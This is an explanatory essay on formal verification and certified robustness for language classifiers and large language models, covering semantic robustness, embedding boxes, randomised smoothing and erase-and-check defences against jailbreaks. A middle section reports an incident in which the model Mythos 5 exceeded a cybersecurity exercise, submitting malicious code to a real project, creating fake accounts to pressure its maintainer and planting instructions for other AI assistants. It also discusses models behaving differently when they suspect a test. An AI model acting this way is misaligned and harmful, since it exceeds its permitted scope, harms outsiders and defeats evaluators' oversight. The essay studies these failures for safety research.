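La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argued that the usual notion of robustness does not suit language. A norm ball can contain a vector that changes the classifier's answer but corresponds to no word. That vector prevents a proof of robustness even though no text could cause the error. Limiting the ball to real words solves this problem, but replacing words one at a time still can't turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller". If "good" and "bad" are neighbours, training for robustness may also teach a classifier to ignore the difference between them.

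They propose semantic robustness instead. It starts with a linguistic rule R, which turns a text s into a set of new texts, such as its negations. An ideal judge, the oracle, knows the right answer for each text and rejects any that is irrelevant to the task, such as a risotto recipe among film reviews. Let p be the model's performance on the task, p′ its performance on the texts that the rule generates, and τ a small tolerance. The model is semantically robust for R and s if

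E[p′] ≥ p − τ

where E is the average over the generated texts. If p is 0.90 and τ is 0.05, the model must reach at least 0.85 on the new texts. Local robustness requires the answer to stay the same, whereas semantic robustness requires it to be right. When the rule negates a review, the model has to change its answer.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska tested this on networks with about 40,000 parameters that classify film reviews as positive or negative. They trained 20 networks of each of four types, which averaged about 90% accuracy on ordinary test reviews. They generated the new texts from templates with gaps for adjectives, actors and film genres. One template for mixed sentiment produces "A very bad plot for a very good movie", which counts as positive. The next table shows accuracy on these texts before and after adding examples of the same phenomenon to the training data.

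| Network | Negation | Mixed sentiment | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 40% → 41% | 47% → 49% | 51% → 53% |
| Convolutional | 40% → 42% | 50% → 53% | 47% → 47% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 48% → 64% | 51% → 64% | 56% → 48% |
| Self-attention | 48% → 60% | 55% → 56% | 52% → 62% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a network with 90% accuracy on ordinary reviews may be unable to handle a simple "not". BERT, a much larger language model pre-trained on a great deal of unlabelled text, did far better, scoring 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 85% on sarcasm. A very deep LSTM without pre-training reached only 58% on negation. The authors suspect that pre-training matters more than depth or attention.

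They also trained networks for classical robustness, using interval bounds. For fully connected networks, accuracy on mixed sentiment fell from 47% to below 30%, but for convolutional networks, accuracy on negation rose from 38% to as much as 50%, a statistically significant gain. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that such networks did no better than ordinary ones and sometimes worse. The experiments show that robustness in a norm ball does not ensure an understanding of negation, but not that it generally does harm.

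The definition relies on an oracle, which nobody has. The experiments use templates instead, and the people who wrote the templates chose the labels. Some labels are debatable. For example, "It is false that this comedy movie is extremely good" counts as negative, although such a film could still be good. Both of the printed templates for sarcasm are negative reviews. If most of the others are negative too, a network could score well by always answering "negative". This might explain why the sarcasm results for one group of convolutional networks averaged 64% with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

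Semantic robustness is an average over generated texts, so an attacker can still pick texts on which the model fails. The definition is closer than a norm ball to what people want from a language model, but the experiments measure only test accuracy.

### Boxes around a meaning

The Edinburgh group still set out to prove robustness, but over a different kind of region. The AISEC project's page, *AI Secure and Explainable by Construction*, listed chatbots as one of two application areas. In *NLP Verification* (2024), Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues studied two small classifiers that could screen a chatbot's incoming messages. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", which new laws may require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other recognises medical questions, which a chatbot might do better not to answer. Their data sets have 6,800 and 2,917 sentences respectively.

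For each sentence that the classifier should recognise, a program generates variants. Some contain typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), some drop, repeat or reorder words, and others are rephrasings by a language model. An embedding model turns the sentence and its variants into vectors, and the region is the smallest box that contains them all. If three vectors are (0.2, 0.5), (0.3, 0.4) and (0.25, 0.7), the box extends from 0.2 to 0.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second. Before drawing the box, the team rotates the axes to match the directions in which the vectors vary most, which makes the box tighter.

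Casadio and colleagues tested whether such boxes are better than norm balls by comparing them with cubes around each medical question. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier, on a classifier trained in the ordinary way. The last column shows how many of 11,209 generated variants lie inside the regions, whether or not ERAN proved them safe.

| Region | Regions proved | Variants inside |
|---|---|---|
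| Cube, up to 0.005 in each direction | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, up to 0.05 in each direction | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Box around rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The small cubes are easy to verify but contain only ten of the variants, so the proofs are of almost no use. The boxes contain about as many variants as the larger cubes, and ERAN verified ten times as many boxes as larger cubes. Part of this advantage comes from the choice of verifier, because the ratio was much smaller with Marabou, a complete verifier, which verified 61.57% of the boxes and 37.96% of the larger cubes.

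The team then trained classifiers on the worst points an attack found inside the boxes. This raised the share of boxes around rephrasings that Marabou could verify to 82.24%, while α,β-CROWN could verify 88.41%. Simply adding the rephrasings to the training data reduced Marabou's share to 38.22%.

### How many sentences fall inside

A proof for a box is useful only if future sentences with the same meaning fall inside it and sentences with other meanings do not. For the final experiments, the team generated up to 16 variants of each sentence, with rephrasings by the chatbot Vicuna. Before drawing the boxes, they removed variants whose vectors differed too much in direction from the original's. These are the best results, which used Sentence-BERT as the embedding model and Marabou as the verifier.

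| | Questions about identity | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes proved | 21.89% of 3,400 | 73.47% of 989 |
| Variants of the right class inside a proved box | 9,530 of 44,013 (21.65%) | 10,964 of 15,530 (70.6%) |
| Boxes containing a variant of the other class | 3 of 3,400 (0.09%) | 0 of 989 |
| Variants of the other class inside a proved box | 101 of 40,270 (0.25%) | 0 of 12,709 |

Casadio and colleagues call the percentage in the second row generalisability and present it as an estimate of how many unseen sentences the boxes capture. But by the paper's definitions, the variants counted seem to be the ones the team used to draw the boxes. If so, every variant that passed the filter is in its own box by construction, and the percentage mostly repeats the share of boxes proved. The medical figures fit this explanation. The filter kept 14,943 variants, and 73.47% of that is 10,979,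 close to the 10,964 reported. The 21.65% and 70.6% figures are therefore weak evidence about paraphrases that real users would write. A better test would use questions from people who had no part in building the boxes.

The third row also looks slightly better than it should because it includes boxes that Marabou failed to prove. Marabou proved only about 740 identity boxes, and three of those is 0.4%. The intruders include "You a chump", a variant of "Are you a chump?". The classifier now provably treats "You a chump" as a question about the chatbot's identity. This error is harmless because the chatbot would only say that it is a machine. If the boxes were meant to contain only safe requests, the same kind of error could let a dangerous one through.

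The variants can also be wrong. Two people compared 290 pairs of original and altered sentences. For Vicuna's rephrasings of questions about identity, one person thought that 20% no longer belonged in the original class, and the other thought 24%. They often disagreed about which ones. Vicuna turned the medical query "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and "Where did my period go??" into a request for help finding it. Each bad variant can stretch a box into a part of the space that the box should not cover, and a verifier cannot detect this.

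### What safeNLP verifies

The Edinburgh group used this method to create safeNLP, the text benchmark in the verification competition. *ANTONIO* (Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced the Python library that generates such problems. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the 2025 version of safeNLP has two networks, one for each data set. Each network has 30 inputs, 128 hidden units and two outputs, which makes 4,226 weights and biases. Each of the 1,080 properties has a time limit of 20 seconds. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues listed safeNLP among the benchmarks that the tool ACT attempted.

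The Edinburgh experiments verify the classifier but not the embedding model that turns each sentence into a vector. That model, a version of Sentence-BERT, has 22 million parameters, more than 5,000 times as many as the classifier. Marabou proves that the classifier gives the same answer for every vector in a box, but a single typing error could move a sentence's vector out of the box, where the proof does not apply.

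The certificate also does not help much once a sentence has arrived, because the system has to calculate E(s) and can then run the classifier, which takes very little time. The certificate would be most useful beforehand, as a guarantee about sentences that nobody has written yet, but that guarantee depends on where the unverified model will place them.

Larger embedding models did not help. With models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, Marabou verified at most 12% of the identity boxes and 25% of the medical ones. The boxes from these models were far larger in volume, which makes them harder to verify.

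Casadio and colleagues suggest placing the small classifier in front of a large language model and sending the identity questions it recognises to a simple rule-based program. The classifier may be worth having even without the proofs. When they instead prompted the language model Vicuna to give a fixed reply to questions about its identity, it missed about four in ten of them, and at least five of its replies identified it as human. The trained classifier caught about 99% of such questions in the test set, though roughly 15% of the sentences it flagged were false alarms. If the classifier misses a question, the message goes on to the language model, and no certificate covers the reply.

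## Whether local certificates bear on the safety of general-purpose systems

Large language models and the agents built on them are general-purpose systems, which people use for open-ended tasks. A certificate for one classifier's answer around one input covers very little of what such a system does. To conclude from such certificates that a system is safe, one needs five premises:

1. Every input in a certified region deserves the same answer.
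2. The certified regions contain the inputs that the system will meet in use.
3. Verifiers can handle models of the size now in use.
4. The failures people fear are changes of answer caused by small changes of input.
5. A system with a safe component is itself safe.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang claim much less than this. They present certification as a technique for individual critical decisions and assume that safety also needs regulated processes and clear accountability. The premises are still worth testing separately, because they fail for different reasons and some can be repaired.

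### Inputs that deserve a different answer

Local robustness rules out networks that change their answer too easily. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite fault, where a network keeps its answer when it should change it. They define an invariance adversarial example as an input altered, within the permitted distance, so that people put it in a new class but the network does not.

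The researchers used MNIST because it was the only image collection on which anyone had made networks robust over large norm balls. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a pattern for altering the digit within the norm limit. The researchers also altered digits by hand. An alteration succeeded if more than 70% of the people who labelled the result agreed on a new digit.

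| Largest change per pixel | Method | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | program | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | program | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

A proof showed that, for 87% of the test images, one network gave the right label to every image within a distance of 0.4. On the altered digits, the network agreed with people on only 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. These figures follow almost directly from the table. People changed their answer on 88% of the handmade images, so a network that provably keeps its answer can agree with them on only about 12%. The proof was correct, but the network made these mistakes because it kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed.

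Choosing a smaller region makes it safer to assume that every image inside it has the same correct label. At 0.4, white strokes can fade to 0.6 and the black background can brighten to 0.4, which leaves little of the original contrast. Nobody would relabel a picture after a change of 1/255 per pixel. But the training can still have side effects outside the certified region. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained for robustness to changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their altered digits than undefended networks were.

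A better measure of distance might allow larger regions. L2 is a poor one for photographs, since replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can move a picture no further than random noise that leaves the bird easy to recognise. Ideally, any two pictures of the same class would be closer together than two pictures of different classes. But with such a measure, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every new picture perfectly, by giving it the label of the nearest example. Finding the right distance is therefore as hard as the task the network was trained for. The same difficulty arises in language, with negations and paraphrases.

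### Covering the inputs met in use

The first premise is true for small regions, but each one covers a tiny share of the possible pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L-infinity ball of radius 1/255 is a box 2/255 wide in each dimension, so it takes 128 boxes to cover the range of one number (255/2 = 127.5, rounded up). Covering all possible pictures takes 128^3072 boxes, or about 10^6473.

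Covering every possible picture takes at least 128^3072 boxes, however they are arranged. There are 128^3072 pictures in which every number is a multiple of 1/127. Any two of them differ by at least 1/127 in some number, which is slightly more than the width of a box, so no box can contain two of them. Restricting the count to 8-bit pictures reduces it only to about 10^5943. Halving the radius multiplies the original count by more than 10^919, because it then takes 255 boxes instead of 128 to cover the range of one number.

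Nearly all of these pictures look like noise. But even if 30 numbers were enough to describe any natural picture of this size, and each number needed 128 steps, there would still be about 10^63 boxes, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 pictures.

A system can run the verifier on each picture as it arrives, so nobody has to certify all the regions in advance. This also helps against an attacker, because distance is symmetric. If the network provably gives the same answer throughout the ball around the received picture, and the attacker started from a picture inside that ball, the attack has not changed the answer. One of the networks trained by De Palma and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 63.78% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255, so the check should succeed on at least about 64% of new pictures from the same source.

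This is a good answer to part of Goodfellow and Papernot's 2017 objection that nobody can list the relevant inputs beforehand. But the check establishes only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. The forecast of 64% also holds only while the pictures come from the same source. A general-purpose system has no fixed source of inputs, since people keep giving it tasks that its developers didn't foresee, and a test set provides little evidence of how often certification would succeed on those tasks.

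Local certificates also require a verification run at every decision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend certification where safety or security is critical, and less demanding diagnostic methods elsewhere, because certification takes so much computation. Their survey leaves out global robustness, the stability of a network's answers over the whole input space.

### From 76,000 parameters to a trillion

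The image transformers in the verification competition have at most 76,000 parameters. The largest language models have a trillion or more, at least 13 million times as many. Kaulen and colleagues, who ran the competing tools in 2025, still call neural network verification an open problem. The graphics processors in their machines had at most 24 GB of memory, while storing a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes 2,000 GB, not counting the memory a verifier needs to calculate bounds.

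Bigger computers would help with storage, but language models add other difficulties. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens has about 10 million variants that differ in one token and about 50 trillion that differ in two. A model also generates its reply one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof about a reply of 500 tokens would have to cover 500 successive runs of the model, and if one token could differ, every later token could too.

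The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, as the competition's large image network shows, so the gap may be smaller than a factor of 13 million suggests. Still, no result so far suggests that a complete proof about a trillion-parameter model will be possible soon.

A more practical reply is that some methods don't use the model's internals. They run the model many times on altered inputs and draw a conclusion from its answers, so a larger model increases the computation needed for each run but doesn't make the mathematics harder. These methods certify the outcome of a vote or a filter's decision.

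In 2023, Huang's group at Liverpool and its collaborators surveyed how verification and validation could be applied to large language models. They sorted known weaknesses into inherent issues, attacks and unintended bugs, and considered four kinds of response: falsification and evaluation, verification, runtime monitoring, and regulation and ethical use. They treated proof as one of several techniques for use over the life of a model.

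### An attack that should have stopped

A robustness failure is an answer that changes when it should stay the same, but a serious incident in 2026 involved the opposite failure. In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a "capture the flag" exercise, which required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

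In the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped the malicious submission. An agent on a long task periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet connection was real. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns.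 A simulator produced the results of its actions, so nothing reached the outside world.

The additions did not lower the rate of attack, and even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. But when the researchers asked it about the situation directly, about four additions were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

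In verification terms, the decision to attack was locally robust. Each of the 16 additions can be present or absent, which gives 2^16 = 65,536 possible summaries. If a verifier had proved that the model takes the same action on all of them, the proof would have been a valid certificate of local robustness, even though the certified action was an attack on a real person. An image classifier makes the same kind of error when it still reads a digit as a 3 after someone has changed it into a 5.

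When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 attacked in only three of 25 runs. Facts that implied the same prohibition had not worked at all. A useful specification would require the model to stop whenever its information shows that the target is a real outsider. An exact version would have to define when a text shows this, which is as hard as defining which pictures contain a pedestrian.

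In the same replay, six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they classified it as causing real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 other simulated exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
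| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. All the evidence comes from cybersecurity exercises, so it does not show how often such failures occur elsewhere.

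Sensitivity to small changes still matters. Adding 20 meaningless tokens to a harmful request can make a language model comply with it, which is very close to a classic adversarial example. The lower rates of the newer Anthropic models are a subtler case. These models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become better behaved or only better at recognising a test. If a model behaves well when it notices signs of a test and badly when it doesn't, it is not robust, because that difference ought not to affect its behaviour. However, nobody knows how to define a region that contains only a test and its real counterpart.

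### Safe parts and safe systems

The incident also shows that a certified component may contribute little to safety. The exercise was legitimate, so a filter that blocks harmful prompts would have been right to let it through, certified or not. Creating an account, proposing a change to a project and commenting on it are individually ordinary actions. The harm came from their combination, the content of the code and the fact that the maintainer had no part in the exercise.

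A monitor may fail along with the component it watches. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

More encouragingly, a system can be safe even if one of its components is not. If the exercise had run on machines with no route to the internet, the malicious code could not have reached the maintainer, whatever Mythos 5 did. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its usual practice at the time, and Anthropic's additional cyber safeguards were off. AISI now writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Engineers can check that a machine has no route to the internet, and in favourable cases prove it, without analysing the model's weights, because the route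 depends on ordinary hardware and software.

Similarly, in the car proof from Edinburgh, the network's certificate alone did not show that the car would stay on the road, and most of the argument concerned the wind, the sensor and the steering. Restricting an agent's access to the world is difficult because much of its usefulness depends on that access. Preventing an agent from sending messages would stop it from sending harmful ones, but would also stop it from booking a flight.

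### Randomised smoothing

Some certificates carry over to large models, because computing them only requires running the model. The best-known method is randomised smoothing. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, trace it to work on images by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019.

The program makes many copies of a picture, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and runs the network on all of them. The most frequent answer wins. Suppose that at least a share p of all possible noisy copies gives the winning class, with p above one half. Then no change to the original picture with an L2 size below

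R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.32 if p is 0.9 and 0.58 if p is 0.99.

The proof works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, the boundary between the classes is flat, with the share p of the cloud on one side. The centre of the cloud is then exactly R from the boundary, and the vote cannot change until the centre crosses it.

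This avoids the need for bounds on the network's inner layers, but it has drawbacks. The certificate applies to the vote, so the deployed system has to use the vote and run the network many times for every decision. Noise also makes pictures harder to recognise, so a larger σ usually reduces accuracy. Finally, p has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, one can claim with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies that all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 3.8σ.

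### Voting on prompts

A program can't add Gaussian noise to a word, so smoothing for language models has to change the text in another way. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers), randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters have changed.

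*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) objects that this rarely holds in practice. For two common attacks, the success rate falls exponentially as more characters change, rather than dropping to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k characters have changed. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model answers 11 copies, each with at least k changes. If the attack succeeds or fails independently on each copy, the chance that it works on a majority is about 0.03%.

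The new assumption is more realistic but still an assumption about the attack. Someone has to estimate ε from known attacks, and a new attack that still works after more typing errors would have a larger ε. A norm-ball certificate, by contrast, covers every change within the ball, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The Oxford-led work by Cheng and colleagues aims for a guarantee of this stronger kind. The program leaves the fixed parts of the input, such as the developer's instructions, untouched. From the N tokens of the user's prompt it keeps k at random and hides the rest. It does this many times, and the model votes on whether to refuse. An attacker who has replaced R of the tokens affects only those votes in which at least one replaced token is visible. The share of unaffected votes is

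P = C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from N. Keeping fewer tokens makes P larger but leaves the model less text to judge. Ordinary language models do badly with such gaps, so Cheng and colleagues first train the model on partly hidden prompts.

The printed condition for a certificate is that the winner's share of the votes must exceed the loser's by more than 1 − 2P, which appears to be a mistake. In the worst case, the attacker switches every affected vote from the winner to the loser, which reduces the gap by 2 × (1 − P). The gap must therefore exceed 2 − 2P.

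The printed and correct conditions give very different results. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, the program keeps five, and 96% of the votes are for refusal, a gap of 0.92. With two replaced tokens, P is 0.55, so the correct condition requires a gap of 0.89 and the certificate holds. With three, it requires a gap of more than 1, which is impossible. The printed condition would certify up to eight replaced tokens, even though P is then 0.05 and the attacker affects 95% of the votes.

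Cheng and colleagues also call the certificate deterministic, but it depends on a sample of votes and a confidence level, typically 99.9%. They describe an attacker who can insert and delete tokens, but the calculation compares prompts position by position, so it covers only replacements.

The experimental results don't depend on the formula. On Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. The model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% under a method that alters characters. This is evidence that the method defends well against the attacks tested. With the corrected condition, it could also give valid certificates, though for fewer tokens.

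### Erase and check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler method with a firmer guarantee. The method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the prompt and on shortened versions of it, and flags the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

Suppose an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request. The procedure removes one token from the end, then two, and so on up to 20. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so if the filter recognises that request as harmful, the procedure must flag the attack. This holds for any added tokens and any filter, however large.

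The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on harmful prompts that nobody has attacked. Llama 2 detected 92% of 520 such prompts, and DistilBERT, a much smaller model trained for the task, detected 100% of 120. For comparison, an attack that added 20 tokens had reduced the share of harmful prompts that GPT-3.5 handled correctly to as little as 16%.

The amount of computation depends on where the attacker may add tokens. If they may only be added at the end of the prompt, a limit of 20 tokens requires 20 extra runs of the filter. A single block at any position requires roughly one run for each combination of position and length. If the tokens may be scattered, the procedure has to try every subset of tokens up to the limit. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a limit of six, that makes 60,460 versions including the original. With DistilBERT, Kumar and colleagues measured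 an average of 0.32 seconds per prompt for two scattered tokens, 4.59 seconds for four and 28.11 seconds for six.

The procedure can also flag harmless prompts. "How do I build a bomb shelter?" becomes a harmful request when the last word is removed, so if the filter correctly flags the shorter question, the procedure must flag the longer one too. This is a small invariance failure, in which the certificate guarantees the wrong answer because the added word makes the request harmless. But in tests with tokens added at the end, the procedure passed 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT.

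The guarantee does not cover reworded requests, since erasing tokens does not restore the original wording. Nor does it cover the 8% of harmful prompts that Llama 2 missed. The certificate covers only the filter, so if a prompt passes, nothing is proved about the reply or what an agent then does with it.

These methods suit guardrails, the checks that developers place around a model. The Edinburgh group's small classifiers play this role for a chatbot's incoming messages, and their certificates cover regions of sentence vectors. A certified guardrail makes one known route of attack harder, with drawbacks that developers can measure. It would not have affected Mythos 5, whose instructions were harmless.

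### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and a large group of co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out a more ambitious programme, called "guaranteed safe AI", for proving that a system's effects on the world are acceptable. Its world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, its safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and its verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

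This plan doesn't need most of the five premises. The property concerns the consequences of actions, so a system can violate it by repeating an action when it should change it, and the proof covers the system together with its surroundings. The Edinburgh car is a small example of the plan, with a few equations as the world model and the edges of the road as the specification.

The main objection is to the world model, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the real world. Engineers have known about these limits of formal verification for decades. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that one kind of proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He broadly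 favoured using AI to write formally verified software, but said it was "not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". He also thought that developing only such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

Supporters accept that formal methods are not yet widely used and that this is some evidence of serious obstacles. They reply that verification will be needed more, because attackers with capable AI will find weaknesses that ordinary testing misses, and that theorem-proving AI will make verified software and hardware much easier to produce.

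AI systems now write machine-checked proofs of difficult theorems, so the prediction about theorem proving has largely come true. This makes the supporters' case much stronger for computer systems, where people designed the rules and can write them down. Chip designers already prove parts of a processor correct, such as its division unit, and test the whole design by simulation. Proving that an agent's software cannot open a forbidden network connection is a similar task.

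Better provers help much less with the world model. A prover can derive what follows from a description of a cell or a city, but it can't check whether the description is right. The specification has the same problem. To prove that an agent's messages will not harm anyone, somebody must define harm and model how people respond to what they read. The critics seem to be right on this point.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed around these ideas, includes Komendantskaya and Atkey's project on quantitative logics. In 2026 Komendantskaya described the programme as "running at full speed". These logics could make it easier to state a property exactly and to train a network to satisfy it. Researchers would still have to decide which properties an open-ended system should have and build a world model good enough to prove them in.
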